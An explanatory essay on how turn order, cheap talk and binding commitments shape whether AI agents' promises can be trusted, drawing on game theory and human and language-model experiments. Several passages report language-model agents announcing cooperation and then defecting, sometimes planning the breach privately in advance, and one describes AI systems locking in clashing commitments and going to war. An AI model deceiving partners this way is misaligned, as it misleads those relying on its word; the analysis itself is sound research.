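# Simultaneous and Sequential Moves: Which Makes AI Agents' Promises More Trustworthy?

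## Promises, turn order and trust in games between agents

AI agents that negotiate, trade or divide up work for people often tell one another what they are about to do. Such a statement is a promise, even if nothing enforces it. How much the other side should rely on it is an old question in game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. The answer may depend on whether the agents act simultaneously, without seeing each other's moves, or take turns and see the moves made before theirs.

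Suppose two firms run the same kind of machine and leave its upkeep to AI agents. Each agent can share its repair records with the other firm (cooperate) or withhold them (defect). If both share, each firm gains 3. If both withhold, each gains 1. If only one shares, its firm gains nothing and the other firm gains 5. The agents talk, see that both firms do better if both share than if both withhold, and promise each other to share. They then move either simultaneously or sequentially. In the simultaneous version, each agent sends a sealed choice to a server, which opens both at once. In the sequential version, agent A moves first, and agent B sees what A uploaded before choosing.

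With sealed orders, A earns more by withholding than by sharing, regardless of B's choice. It earns 5 rather than 3 if B shares, and 1 rather than 0 if B withholds. Withholding is therefore a dominant action, meaning one that is better whatever the other side does. B faces the same payoffs, so both withhold and each firm ends up with 1. This pair of choices is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither agent could earn more by changing only its own choice. Mutual sharing is not an equilibrium, because either agent could go from 3 to 5 by withholding instead.

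Game theorists solve the sequential version by backward induction, working out the last mover's best choice first and then the choice before it. If A has shared, B earns 5 by withholding and 3 by sharing. If A has withheld, B earns 1 by withholding and 0 by sharing. B therefore withholds in both cases. This means A would earn 0 by sharing and 1 by withholding, so A withholds too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* reaches the same result for two prisoners who have agreed to keep silent. Even after seeing the first prisoner keep the agreement, the second does better by breaking it. According to the entry, the simultaneous and sequential versions of many other games have different outcomes.

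The promises achieved so little because they were cheap talk. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) defines this as costless, nonbinding and nonverifiable messages that may affect what the listener believes. A binding commitment is a promise that a rule, contract or program forces the agent to carry out. If the server had refused any order that contradicted a promise, neither agent could have earned the 5, and both would have shared. According to the paper, cheap talk can still matter because listeners respond to it, even though it has no direct effect on payoffs. A misled listener makes mistakes that can also hurt the speaker, and how much they hurt depends on how closely the two sides' interests align.

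### Where order enters

A game is simultaneous if each player chooses without knowing the other's choice, even if they choose at different times. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of two businesses planning marketing campaigns. One may settle its plan months before the other, but the game is simultaneous if neither knows the other's plan when it decides. This distinction is especially important in software, because programs usually run one step at a time. In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (Lorè, Zhu and Heydari, 2026), language models exchanged messages before each move of a repeated game. The program generated the two messages one after the other, but it held back the first and revealed both together, so the exchange was still simultaneous. Conversely, an agent that reads its rival's order a millisecond before sending its own is playing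 a sequential game.

Order in a game can refer to four different things: which agent speaks first, which makes a binding commitment first, which acts first, and when the actions are revealed. Much of the disagreement about which order makes promises trustworthy comes from confusing these.

Speaking order matters even when messages are not binding. Farrell and Rabin discuss a couple who would rather spend the evening together than apart, though one prefers the opera and the other a prize fight. If only one of them announces a plan, the other has good reason to follow. If both announce plans and name different places, their messages don't help them coordinate. Farrell and Rabin also cite an experiment on a similar game, in which two-way communication coordinated players much less well than one-way communication.

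The side that binds itself first can gain an advantage. The Nobel Prize's *Robert Aumann's and Thomas Schelling's Contributions to Game Theory* (2005), a background paper on that year's economics laureates, retells Schelling's example of a general who burns the bridges behind his own troops. Because his army can no longer retreat, the enemy must plan for it to stay. The tactic works only if the commitment is irreversible or undoing it would bring heavy losses. If both sides bind themselves to incompatible demands, they may end up in the fight they wanted to avoid.

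The two versions of the repair-records deal differ in the order in which the agents act. Acting later gives an agent information that it can use to reward cooperation or to exploit it.

When actions are revealed is another separate matter. If the server reveals sealed orders as soon as both agents have chosen, each agent knows what the other did before any further deal. If the server never published the orders, each agent would have to guess what the other did from its own results. The Nobel Prize paper lists delay in observing others' behaviour as one factor that makes cooperation harder to sustain.

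Real experiments combine these orders. In the repeated games in *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), five language-model agents announce their intentions in turn, each seeing the announcements before its own. They then choose their actions privately and simultaneously, without being bound by what they announced, and after each round every agent sees what the others did. Because the agents speak in turn but never act in turn, the results cannot show whether sequential action would have made them keep the same promises.

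### Three games and the gain from breaking a promise

The repair-records deal is a Prisoner's Dilemma, the best-known game in the field but in some ways an unusual one. Two other games are also relevant. In the Stag Hunt, two hunters can catch a stag only together, but either can catch rabbits alone. In Snowdrift, also called Chicken, two drivers are stuck behind the same snowdrift. Each would prefer that the other shovelled, but would rather shovel alone than stay stuck.

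Four letters stand for the payoffs in all three games. R is the reward each agent gets when both cooperate, and P is the punishment each gets when both defect. T is the temptation, the payoff to an agent that defects against a cooperator, and S is the "sucker's payoff" the cooperator gets. Lorè and colleagues assign 5 to the highest-ranked payoff in each game, then 3, 1 and 0, so the games differ only in which letter gets which number. In each cell below, A's payoff comes first.

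Prisoner's Dilemma (T=5, R=3, P=1, S=0):

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Stag Hunt (R=5, T=3, P=1, S=0):

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 5, 5 | 0, 3 |
| A defects | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Snowdrift (T=5, R=3, S=1, P=0):

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 3, 3 | 1, 5 |
| A defects | 5, 1 | 0, 0 |

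Only the Prisoner's Dilemma has a dominant action. The Stag Hunt has two equilibria in which the agents do not randomise, one where both cooperate and one where both defect. In the corresponding Snowdrift equilibria, one agent shovels and the other sits in the car.

Suppose now that both agents have said "I will cooperate". The deviation gain is what an agent earns by breaking its promise while the other keeps its own, minus what it earns by keeping it. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, define the quantity for any number of agents. In simpler notation it is

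$$\Delta_i = u_i(d_i, m_{-i}) - u_i(m_i, m_{-i}),$$

where $u_i$ is agent *i*'s payoff, $d_i$ is what it does, $m_i$ is what it announced, and $m_{-i}$ is what the others announced and are assumed to do. With two agents who have both promised to cooperate, this comes to T − R. The last column of the table drops the assumption that the other agent keeps its word.

| Game | Deviation gain (T − R) | Gain from breaking if the other breaks too (P − S) |
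|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 5 − 3 = 2 | 1 − 0 = 1 |
| Stag Hunt | 3 − 5 = −2 | 1 − 0 = 1 |
| Snowdrift | 5 − 3 = 2 | 0 − 1 = −1 |

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent gains by breaking its promise whether or not its partner keeps theirs. In the Stag Hunt, an agent loses 2 by breaking its promise if its partner keeps theirs and gains 1 if its partner breaks theirs, so each agent's better choice depends on what it expects the other to do. In Snowdrift the incentives are reversed, and an agent does best to defect if its partner will cooperate and to cooperate if its partner will defect.

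A listener may have reason to doubt a promise even when the deviation gain is negative. Farrell and Rabin call a promise self-committing if its maker would want to keep it once the listener believed it, and self-signalling if its maker would want the listener to believe it only when the maker meant to keep it. "I will cooperate" is neither in the Prisoner's Dilemma. In the Stag Hunt it is self-committing, because an agent that expects its partner to cooperate earns 5 by cooperating and 3 by defecting. It is not self-signalling, because an agent that plans to defect would make the same promise, since it earns 3 if its partner cooperates and 1 if its partner defects.

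In Snowdrift, the deviation gain of 2 assumes that both agents have promised to cooperate. If only A promises and B believes it, B's best reply is to defect, and A is then better off keeping its word (1) than breaking it (0). A's promise is therefore self-committing, although A would have been wiser not to make it.

### Three measures of a trustworthy promise

One measure of a promise's trustworthiness is the agent's incentive to keep it. Anyone can compute this incentive from the payoffs before the agents move, most simply as the deviation gain. It describes the agents' situation, and it predicts their behaviour only to the extent that they respond to payoffs.

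The break rate is the share of promises that the agent's action then contradicts. In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, where the experimenters assigned the announcements, Shi and colleagues found an average break rate of 56.6% across nine models. *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* (2026) instead uses mutual information, which measures how much an agent's message narrows down its next action, whatever the message literally says. It treats a score near zero as the mark of lying, but this can miss some lies. An agent that varied its announcements and always did the opposite would break every promise and still score high, because a listener could learn to predict its actions by reversing its announcements.

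The remaining measure is whether the listener gains by relying on the promise, and the answer differs across the three games. Let *k* be the share of promises to cooperate that the promiser keeps. In the Stag Hunt, a listener who cooperates in response earns 5*k* on average, and one who defects earns 3*k* + (1 − *k*). Cooperating is better whenever *k* exceeds one third, so a partner who breaks six promises in ten is still worth relying on. In a single Prisoner's Dilemma, the listener is better off if the promiser keeps its word, but earns more by defecting than by cooperating at every value of *k*. Snowdrift also has a threshold of one third, but above it the listener earns more by defecting against the promiser.

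These calculations cover a single encounter. When the agents meet again, false promises can also hurt the agent that makes them. In the games in *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games*, when one agent's messages were mostly false promises, trust eroded and the pair became stuck in mutual defection, which was bad for both. Honest messages helped agents find a joint strategy that raised both payoffs.

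Agents can have a low break rate without their promises helping anyone. Suppose the two maintenance agents each announce "I will withhold my records" and then do so. Both keep their word, and each has an incentive to, since sharing alone would lower its payoff from 1 to 0. But both firms earn exactly what they would have earned if the agents had never spoken.

*When Agents Lie*, by Shi and colleagues, reports this happening in a game called the Diner's Dilemma. Five diners split a restaurant bill equally, and each chooses a cheap or an expensive dish. If all order cheap, each earns 3. If all order expensive, each earns 2. A lone diner who orders expensive while the rest order cheap earns 6.8, a gain of 3.8 from deviating. In mixed groups of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, models that newer versions have since replaced, the agents at first mostly announced the cheap dish and then ordered the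 expensive one. By the fourth round they were announcing the expensive dish and ordering it. Their breaks had fallen to zero, and the trust scores they gave one another had risen from about 1.3 to about 4.0 out of 5, but their payoffs stayed at 2 throughout. Groups made up only of Llama 4 Maverick agents announced the expensive dish, almost always ordered the cheap one, and earned 2.99 each. Ranking by break rate alone would therefore place the mixed groups above the Llama groups, even though the mixed groups earned less.

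There are three competing views on how the order of moves affects whether agents' promises can be trusted. The first is that secret simultaneous moves weaken promises, because an agent can break its word before anyone can see the breach and respond. The second is that simultaneous moves protect promises, because no agent can wait for its partner to cooperate and then take advantage. The third is that order matters less than whether the agents can observe one another's actions afterwards and punish a broken promise.

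## The case that secret simultaneous moves weaken promises

Secrecy weakens promises, on this view, because agents that submit sealed orders have only each other's word to go on. A false promise comes to light when the server opens the orders, after the agent that relied on it has acted. If the agents act in turn, the second can respond to what the first did instead of relying on what it said.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Stag Hunt, an agent that trusts a false promise loses P − S, because it cooperates alone and gets S when it could have defected and gotten P. A second mover that sees the other side defect can avoid this loss by defecting too.

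The Prisoner's Dilemma can't show whether secrecy matters, because an agent that cares only about its payoff breaks a promise to cooperate whether moves are simultaneous or sequential. The Stag Hunt is a better test because both agents want the same outcome, and only their doubts about each other can keep them from reaching it.

### The Stag Hunt in both orders

With the Stag Hunt payoffs from before (R=5, T=3, P=1, S=0) and sealed orders, A should cooperate only if B is more than 1/3 likely to do so. For any Stag Hunt, if *p* is the probability, in A's estimate, that B will cooperate, the condition is

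$$p > \frac{P-S}{(R-T)+(P-S)}.$$

The numerator is what A loses by cooperating alone, and R − T is what A gains by cooperating when B does too. The threshold can be much higher than 1/3. If the payoffs are R=9, T=8, P=7 and S=0, it is 7/8, because A gains only 1 by cooperating if B cooperates and loses 7 if B defects. If B keeps two promises in three, A should cooperate in the first game and defect in the second.

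The formula doesn't give the value of *p*, which depends on what B expects A to do, and that depends in turn on what B thinks A expects. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both equilibria, so A can't work out from the payoffs alone which one to expect. A promise would be useful if it could raise *p* above the threshold.

Now suppose A moves first and B sees the move before choosing. If A has cooperated, B earns 5 by cooperating and 3 by defecting, so B cooperates. If A has defected, B earns 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, so B defects. A therefore earns 5 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, so it cooperates. Backward induction leads to mutual cooperation without either agent needing to promise anything.

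A still takes a risk, since it has to count on B to prefer 5 to 3. Suppose A thinks B will reciprocate cooperation with probability *q* and will certainly answer defection with defection. A should then cooperate if 5*q* > 1, or *q* > 1/5. With the harsher payoffs, *q* must be above 7/9, which is not much lower than 7/8. But A only has to believe that B will take the larger of two payoffs after seeing A's move. With sealed orders, A must also believe that B is confident A will cooperate.

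### Aumann's argument

Robert Aumann, who shared the 2005 economics prize with Schelling, argued in *Nash equilibria are not self-enforcing* (1990) that promises cannot supply this confidence when the players choose simultaneously. His example uses the harsher payoffs, which Farrell and Rabin present as a choice between hunting stag and hunting rabbits:

| | Partner hunts stag | Partner hunts rabbits |
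|---|---|---|
| Speaker hunts stag | 9, 9 | 0, 8 |
| Speaker hunts rabbits | 8, 0 | 7, 7 |

The argument runs as follows.

1. Talk is cheap. The speaker can say "I will hunt stag" at no cost and remains free to do either.
2. Either plan could be sensible. A speaker that expects company should hunt stag, and one that doubts it should hunt rabbits, so the listener cannot rule out either intention beforehand.
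3. Whatever it intends, the speaker wants its partner to hunt stag. A stag hunter then earns 9 instead of 0, and a rabbit hunter earns 8 instead of 7.
4. If the promise makes the partner any more likely to hunt stag, a speaker with either intention will therefore make it.
5. Since both kinds of speaker make the same promise, hearing it tells the listener nothing about which kind it is facing.

The last step is an application of Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence. Suppose the listener initially thinks the speaker will cooperate with probability *p*. If speakers who mean to cooperate make the promise with probability *a*, and speakers who mean to defect make it with probability *b*, the listener's revised estimate is

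$$\frac{pa}{pa+(1-p)b}.$$

When *a* and *b* are equal, this equals *p*. A listener whose estimate was below 7/8 before the promise therefore still has an estimate below 7/8 afterwards, and hunts rabbits. *Self-Serving Cheap Talk* (Charness, 2000) quotes Aumann's conclusion that an agreement to play the better equilibrium "conveys no information about what the players will do".

The argument depends mostly on the third step, which makes the promise fail to be self-signalling. A promise to cooperate is self-committing in every Stag Hunt, since R is always greater than T, but self-signalling is a stricter test. *Co-ordination, Spillovers, and Cheap Talk* (Baliga and Morris, 2002) defines it as the condition that, whatever action the speaker takes, the speaker wants the listener to make the best reply to that action. A defector would then have to want its partner to defect too, which requires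 P > T. Both sets of payoffs fail this test, since P is 7 and T is 8 in Aumann's, and P is 1 and T is 3 in those used earlier.

Aumann's objection therefore doesn't apply to every Stag Hunt. If a rabbit hunter earned less alone than with another rabbit hunter, perhaps because driving rabbits takes two people, a speaker planning to hunt rabbits would have good reason to say so.

### Farrell's and Rabin's reply

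Joseph Farrell argued in 1988 that a promise is credible if it is self-committing, meaning that a speaker who expects the listener to believe the promise has no reason to break it. A listener who can follow this reasoning then has no reason to doubt the promise.

On this account, a speaker in Aumann's game would promise to hunt stag while planning to hunt rabbits only if it doubted that its promise would work. If it thinks the listener will believe it with probability *q*, and will otherwise hunt rabbits, it should keep its word when *q* is above 7/8 and break it when *q* is lower. Trust and distrust are therefore both self-confirming, because a speaker keeps its promise only when it is confident enough of being believed. Charness remarks that both positions are internally consistent.

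Farrell and Rabin break the tie by appealing to how people use language. They accept that ignoring all cheap talk can be rational, but point out that people who share a language rarely do this. Listeners start from the literal meaning of a message and ask why the speaker would want them to believe it. Farrell and Rabin concede that a promise to hunt stag is not entirely credible by this test, since a speaker who plans to hunt rabbit would also want the listener to believe it. They nevertheless "suspect that cheap talk will do a good deal" to help the two hunters coordinate.

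The two sides also make different assumptions about when the speaker decides. Farrell wrote that Aumann's criticism is compelling if a player picks its move before its message, but that matters are "rather unclear" if the player speaks first. Aumann treats the promise as a report from a speaker that has already chosen its move and would say the same thing whichever move it chose. In Farrell's view, making the promise can change what the speaker wants to do, because it changes what the speaker expects from the listener.

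Some language-model agents look more like Aumann's speaker. In *When Agents Lie*, Shi and colleagues had each model write a private plan before its announcement. In the conditions with the most broken announcements, the models had already written over 90% of the breaks into their plans. However, those games were not Stag Hunts, and a written plan may not reflect how a model reached its choice.

### Tests of Aumann's argument

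Charness tested the argument on students in Barcelona, who played Stag Hunts for money with a randomly drawn partner each period. One player in each pair marked an intended action on a slip of paper, and the other read it before choosing. In one version, the sender wrote this promise before choosing an action. In another, the sender chose before writing it, and the receiver knew this. The receiver always chose without seeing the sender's action.

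*When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?* (Clark, Kay and Sefton, 1997) instead had both players announce their intended moves simultaneously, by computer, in Manchester. It compared two Stag Hunts. In both, mutual cooperation paid each player 1,000 and cooperating alone paid nothing. In the first game, a defector earned 800 whatever its partner did, so it had no reason to mislead its partner. In the second, a defector earned 900 if its partner cooperated and 700 if not, so it gained if its partner cooperated, as Aumann's argument requires.

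| Experiment | Promises | Condition | Both cooperated after promises to cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charness | One-way | Promise, then choice | 105 of 114 (92%) |
| Charness | One-way | Choice, then promise | 68 of 147 (46%) |
| Clark and colleagues | Two-way | Defector gains nothing from trust | 137 of 148 (93%) |
| Clark and colleagues | Two-way | Defector gains from trust | 32 of 130 (25%) |

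Charness's results fit Farrell's remark about timing. With the same payoffs, joint cooperation after a promise was half as common when the sender had already chosen. But the groups varied widely. Of the six that chose before promising, two cooperated almost throughout and two soon stopped almost entirely.

In a Prisoner's Dilemma that Charness ran as a check, senders promised to cooperate 71 times, but both players cooperated only once. People readily broke promises when doing so earned them more, whatever the other player did, so people keeping their word does not fully explain the high rate in the other version.

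The Manchester results favour Aumann. Without messages, people behaved much the same in both games and rarely managed to cooperate in either. With messages, they made similar announcements in both games but kept their agreements far less often in the game where a defector stood to gain from being trusted. Even so, "no information" is too strong, because Charness reports that cooperative choices in that game rose from 19% without messages to 42% with them.

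Charness also ran the second Manchester game in Barcelona with one-way written promises, and both players cooperated after 101 of the 120 promises. The payoffs alone therefore cannot explain the gap between the two experiments. Charness suggests that two simultaneous promises may be harder to interpret than one, that a written promise may be more convincing than a computer message, or that the two groups of students may have had different expectations of other people. Agents that exchange promises through a server are closer to the Manchester arrangement, so the Barcelona figures probably overstate how often they would cooperate.

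Small language models may not respond to these distinctions. In the repeated games that Lorè and colleagues ran, messages raised joint cooperation by 26 to 30 percentage points in every game, including the Prisoner's Dilemma, where a promise to cooperate is not even self-committing.

### When the speaker may have no intention of cooperating

So far, the listener has known the speaker's payoffs, but an agent dealing with another firm's software often won't know them. Baliga and Morris show that Aumann's objection becomes much harder to overcome when the speaker might be better off defecting whatever the listener does.

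In their example, two firms decide simultaneously whether to invest in something that works only if both invest, such as compatible new software. If both invest, each receives 100. Firm 2's cost of investing is 90. Firm 1's cost is 90 with probability 4/5 and 110 with probability 1/5, and only firm 1 knows which. Each firm's investment also has a side effect of *x* on the other's payoff, whether or not the other invests.

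Firm 1 never invests when its cost is 110. Investing therefore gives firm 2, at best, an 80% chance of gaining 10 and a 20% chance of losing 90, an average loss of 10. Without communication, neither firm invests.

Suppose firm 1 can first announce its cost. If *x* is −1, a high-cost firm 1 would rather that firm 2 didn't invest, so it tells the truth. A low-cost firm 1 also tells the truth, and both firms then invest. If *x* is +1, a high-cost firm 1 still won't invest but wants firm 2 to, so it claims to have low costs. Firm 2 therefore can't believe a claim of low costs, even when it is true, and neither firm invests in any equilibrium, although raising *x* makes joint investment more valuable to both.

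Baliga and Morris have the firms invest simultaneously, but the problem goes away if firm 1 invests first and in public. With *x* at +1, a high-cost firm 1 that invested would earn 100 − 110 + 1 = −9 even if firm 2 followed, so it stays out and earns 0. A low-cost firm 1 invests and earns 11, because firm 2 sees the investment and follows. Since only a low-cost firm 1 would invest, firm 2 can treat the investment as proof of low costs. It couldn't treat a claim that way, because a high-cost firm 1 could make the same claim without losing anything. This is the best argument that secrecy weakens promises, since it holds even when listeners reason perfectly and know that some speakers are lying.

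### Does taking turns remove the uncertainty?

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) simulated a nuclear crisis between language models. Each turn, each model chooses a public signal of what it intends and a private action, and the simulation reveals both actions together. Payne used simultaneous moves to make the models predict their opponents, as leaders in a real crisis must, and wrote that sequential moves would "eliminate this uncertainty and reduce crises to simple backward-induction problems".

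It's true that a second mover doesn't have to guess what the first mover is doing, but knowing the first move has very different effects in different games. The table gives the outcomes for agents that care only about their own payoffs and don't randomise.

| Game | Sealed orders | Moves in turn |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | Both defect | Both defect |
| Stag Hunt | Both cooperate or both defect | Both cooperate |
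| Snowdrift | One cooperates, but it could be either | First mover defects, second cooperates |

In a single Prisoner's Dilemma, taking turns doesn't change the best choice, because defecting is better whatever the other agent does. In the Stag Hunt, taking turns removes the doubt about the other agent's move that prevents cooperation. In Snowdrift, it lets the agent that moves first leave the shovelling to the other.

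Snowdrift also shows that visible moves don't always make promises more trustworthy. When the agents move secretly and simultaneously, an agent that alone promises to shovel does best to keep its word if the other believes it. If A makes that promise and then moves first in full view, it can stay in the car and leave B to shovel. A then earns 5, compared with 1 for keeping its word. B sees the broken promise before it acts, but its best response is to shovel.

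Payne's crises would still have been complex if the players had taken turns. Chess players take turns, but no one plays the opening by working backwards from every possible ending. Payne's games can last 40 turns, with options ranging from surrender to nuclear war. The simulation also sometimes replaces a chosen action with a more aggressive one, and the opponent sees the result without learning that it was an accident. Even an opponent who saw each move before responding would be unsure what the other side had intended and what it would do next.

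Payne also argues that signals matter more when actions are simultaneous, because they are the only way to communicate within a turn. But Payne also writes that a model sees its opponent's signal only on the following turn. If so, the signal cannot be a promise about the current turn, though the models can later compare it with what the opponent did. Even when signals arrive in time, a listener may need them more when moves are secret and simultaneous, but that gives it no extra reason to believe them.

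### The second mover's promise

Visible moves also protect only the agent that acts second. If A acts first, B can check A's promise against A's action, but A has to rely on B's promise while it is still cheap talk. This does little harm in the Stag Hunt, where B wants to keep its promise once A has cooperated, but in the repair-records deal B has a strong incentive to break it.

In the investment example, the outcome depends on who moves first. Suppose *x* is still +1, but firm 2 moves first and firm 1, which alone knows its own costs, moves second. Firm 1 promises to invest if firm 2 does, whether its costs are high or low, because even a high-cost firm gains 1 if firm 2 invests. By investing, firm 2 would earn 11 if firm 1's costs were low and lose 90 if they were high. Because that is an average loss of 9.2, firm 2 doesn't invest, even though every move is visible.

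## The case that moving at the same time protects promises

When agents move in turn, the one that moves last can take what the other has given and then break its promise, knowing exactly what it will gain. In some games the agent that moves first can do as much damage by openly breaking its promise, so that the other can only choose its best response to the breach. Moving at the same time prevents both, because neither agent can see the other's move or reveal its own before both have moved.

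### "I will match you"

Suppose agent A moves first in the repair-records deal and agent B promises, "I will match you." B can choose a separate reply to each of A's moves, so it has four possible plans. A's payoff comes first in each cell.

| B's plan | If A shares | If A withholds |
|---|---|---|
| Always share | 3, 3 | 5, 0 |
| Match A | 3, 3 | 1, 1 |
| Do the opposite of A | 0, 5 | 5, 0 |
| Always withhold | 0, 5 | 1, 1 |

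If A believed B's promise to match, it would share, because it would get 3 for sharing and 1 for withholding. But "always withhold" is still B's best plan in both columns, so A withholds too. Between agents that care only about payoffs, the promise changes nothing, even though both would gain if B could make A believe it.

In *An Essay on Bargaining*, Schelling (1956) wrote, "Whoever goes first, the other has an incentive to cheat." He also saw that simultaneous moves don't solve the problem, because then both sides have an incentive to cheat. Sealed orders do change who bears the risk. When the agents move in turn, only A can lose by trusting, and B knows that its betrayal will yield 5. With sealed orders, both agents can lose by trusting, and a betrayal yields 5 only if the other agent shared.

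That uncertainty could matter to an agent that is somewhat reluctant to break its word. Suppose B breaks a promise only for a gain of more than 1.5. If B sees A share first, it gains 2 by withholding, so it withholds. With sealed orders, if B thinks A will share with probability *k*, its average gain from withholding is 2*k* + (1 − *k*), or 1 + *k*, so B keeps its promise whenever *k* is below one half. This protection is weak, since it disappears once B trusts A to share.

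Schelling's analysis favours taking turns if someone can enforce promises, because one enforceable promise is then enough. If the server forces B to match A's move, A can safely share. When the agents move simultaneously, both promises need enforcing, because an agent that remained free could take the 5.

### Breaking a promise in plain view

In Snowdrift, the first mover profits from taking turns. Suppose both drivers have promised to shovel, which would earn each of them 3. If A goes first and shovels as promised, B will stay in the car and A will earn only 1. A can earn 5 by staying in the car, because B will then shovel. A therefore breaks its promise, and B keeps its own only because shoveling is its best remaining option.

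With sealed orders, A can't count on this. If B will keep its promise with probability *k*, A earns 5*k* on average by staying in the car and 1 + 2*k* by shovelling, so A gains by breaking its promise only if *k* is above one third. A visible breach earns A 5 because B responds to it, but B can't respond to a hidden one, so A gets nothing if B has broken its promise too. This is the best argument for simultaneous moves, since it doesn't depend on either agent having scruples.

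This protection can lower the drivers' combined payoff, though. Besides the two equilibria in which one driver shovels, the sealed version has one in which each driver shovels with probability 1/3, which makes the other's two options equally good. Each then earns 5/3 on average. Nobody shovels four times in nine, and both shovel, as promised, only one time in nine. Taking turns gives the drivers 5 and 1, which is much less equal but adds up to 6 instead of 10/3.

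### The race to commit first

An agent can gain the first mover's advantage without acting if it can bind itself to an action and show the other side that it has. Schelling imagines a society in which the words "cross my heart" are absolutely binding. A buyer who would pay $20,000 for a house says "$16,000, cross my heart", and the seller must accept or lose the sale. If the seller gets in first with "$19,000, cross my heart", the buyer faces the same choice. Whoever speaks first gets the better price, so each has reason to hurry.

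Daniel Kokotajlo's forum post *The Commitment Races problem* (2019) applies this to advanced AI agents that choose actions only for their expected consequences. Such agents give in to a credible commitment once they learn of it, and they exploit others that will give in. Each therefore wants to commit before it learns what the other has done, possibly before it has thought the commitment through. Each agent benefits from committing early, even though they would all do better if they all learned more first.

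As with moves, the order of commitments depends on what each agent knows, not on timing. Committing first gives an agent no advantage if the other side commits without having heard about it. Schelling notes that being unreachable can even be an advantage, because others can't deter an agent from committing if their messages don't get through.

This is why simultaneous choice looks like a remedy. If a server collected sealed commitments and opened them all together, signing early wouldn't influence the other agents. Every agent could think until the deadline, and a fast agent would have no advantage over a slow one. But agents that can't see each other's commitments also can't adjust their own to avoid a conflict.

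### Deadlock

Schelling's buyer and seller run into this when they bargain by post. Each letter binds its writer once it is signed, but the other side learns of it only when it arrives. If the letters cross, the buyer can't pay more than $16,000 and the seller can't take less than $19,000, so there is no sale, although both would have preferred a price in between.

In Kokotajlo's more alarming version, two AI systems separately bind themselves to punish anyone who bullies them. One treats any demand above the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, and the other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, a different formula for dividing gains. When they meet years later, each is bound to resist what the other considers reasonable, and they go to war.

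Economists later put Schelling's argument into formal models. In *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining*, Chlaß and Miettinen (2025) trace this work through Crawford (1982) to Ellingsen and Miettinen (2008), and stress how much the outcome depends on whether a side can back down. In Crawford's model, each side makes its demand before it knows how costly retreat will be, and both may demand a lot, hoping the other will find it easier to give way. Chlaß and Miettinen note that if both sides know the cost of retreat in advance and nothing is left to chance, the models predict agreement, and commitments typically affect only how the sides divide the gains.

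Ellingsen and Miettinen showed, in the summary given by *Commitment in Alternating Offers Bargaining*, that clashing commitments may be unavoidable if the sides can attempt them only before negotiations start and the attempts sometimes fail. A simplified example shows why. Two agents are dividing 10. Each can try to bind itself to taking everything, and each attempt succeeds with probability 0.8. If only one agent is bound, it gets 10. If neither is, they split the money equally, and if both are, they get nothing. The average payoffs are:

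| | B tries to bind itself | B stays flexible |
|---|---|---|
| A tries to bind itself | 1.8, 1.8 | 9, 1 |
| A stays flexible | 1, 9 | 5, 5 |

This is a Prisoner's Dilemma. Trying to bind itself is better for each agent whatever the other does, so both try, and they deadlock with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. The possibility of failure makes this worse by giving an agent a reason to try even when it expects the other to try. If attempts never failed, an agent facing a rival that was sure to bind itself would get nothing whether it tried or not, and might as well give in.

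Turn-taking avoids this kind of deadlock. In Ariel Rubinstein's 1982 model of bargaining, the sides take turns making offers, and the responder accepts the first one. Suppose each round of delay shrinks the prize by a tenth, and call the proposer's share *v*. The responder could refuse and become the proposer in the next round, which is worth 0.9*v* to it now, so it will accept an offer of that much. The proposer keeps the rest, so *v* = 1 − 0.9*v*, which makes *v* about 0.53. Going first gives only a small advantage because the proposer can't bind itself to refuse every later offer.

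People deadlock less than the theory suggests they might. Chlaß and Miettinen had pairs divide 12 euros, with one player proposing a split and the other accepting or rejecting it. When both players could first commit, simultaneously and irrevocably, to a minimum share, both mostly chose an equal split, and in late rounds almost every pair reached agreement. But six euros each is an obvious compromise for two people sharing money, whereas Kokotajlo's two AI systems go to war because they have no such common standard.

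### Exchanging in small steps

Agents that take turns can also reduce what the last mover can gain by breaking its promise. In Schelling's example, two parties each agree to give a million dollars to the Red Cross if the other does. Whichever gives first may find that the other doesn't give. If they alternate small contributions instead, neither risks more than one small contribution.

Suppose each maintenance agent has ten repair records to trade. Sending a record lowers the sender's payoff by 1, perhaps because it loses some advantage over its competitor, and raises the receiver's by 2. If A sends all ten at once and B sends nothing back, A loses 10. If they alternate single records and B stops after receiving the first, A loses only 1. B also loses by stopping early. If it keeps its third record, it saves 1 but gives up seven more rounds, each with a net gain of 1.

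Once A has sent its tenth and last record, B has nothing more to gain and saves 1 by keeping its own. A can foresee this, so it doesn't send its tenth record. B then has nothing to gain by sending its ninth, so it keeps that one too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier record. If both agents know which step is last and care only about their payoffs, small steps reduce the possible loss but give neither agent a reason to begin. This reasoning can't start if neither agent knows which step will be last, which is also why open-ended repeated play can support cooperation.

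Even with a known last step, splitting the exchange greatly reduces the enforcement it needs. Suppose cheating would cost B 1.5 in lost business elsewhere. B would then send its last record, because keeping it saves only 1, and with the last step secure, the earlier ones hold as well. In a single exchange, B would save 10 by cheating, so a loss of 1.5 would not stop it. The method works only for goods that the agents can divide, which rules out a password, because half of one is useless.

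Agents can also take turns giving up options. In *Disarmament Games* (Deng and Conitzer, 2017), two players who alternately bind themselves not to use certain actions can reach outcomes that a commitment by one player alone could not produce. If they can give up only whole actions, deciding whether they can reach a given outcome is NP-complete, meaning that no known method solves every large case quickly. If they can also rule out particular ways of randomising between actions, they can reach every desirable pair of payoffs. Deng and Conitzer (2018) proved a similar result for players that give up resources a fraction at a time. In both models, finer steps make more agreements possible, but each step is a binding commitment, so these results don't show that cheap talk is trustworthy.

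### Promises that bind only if both sides sign

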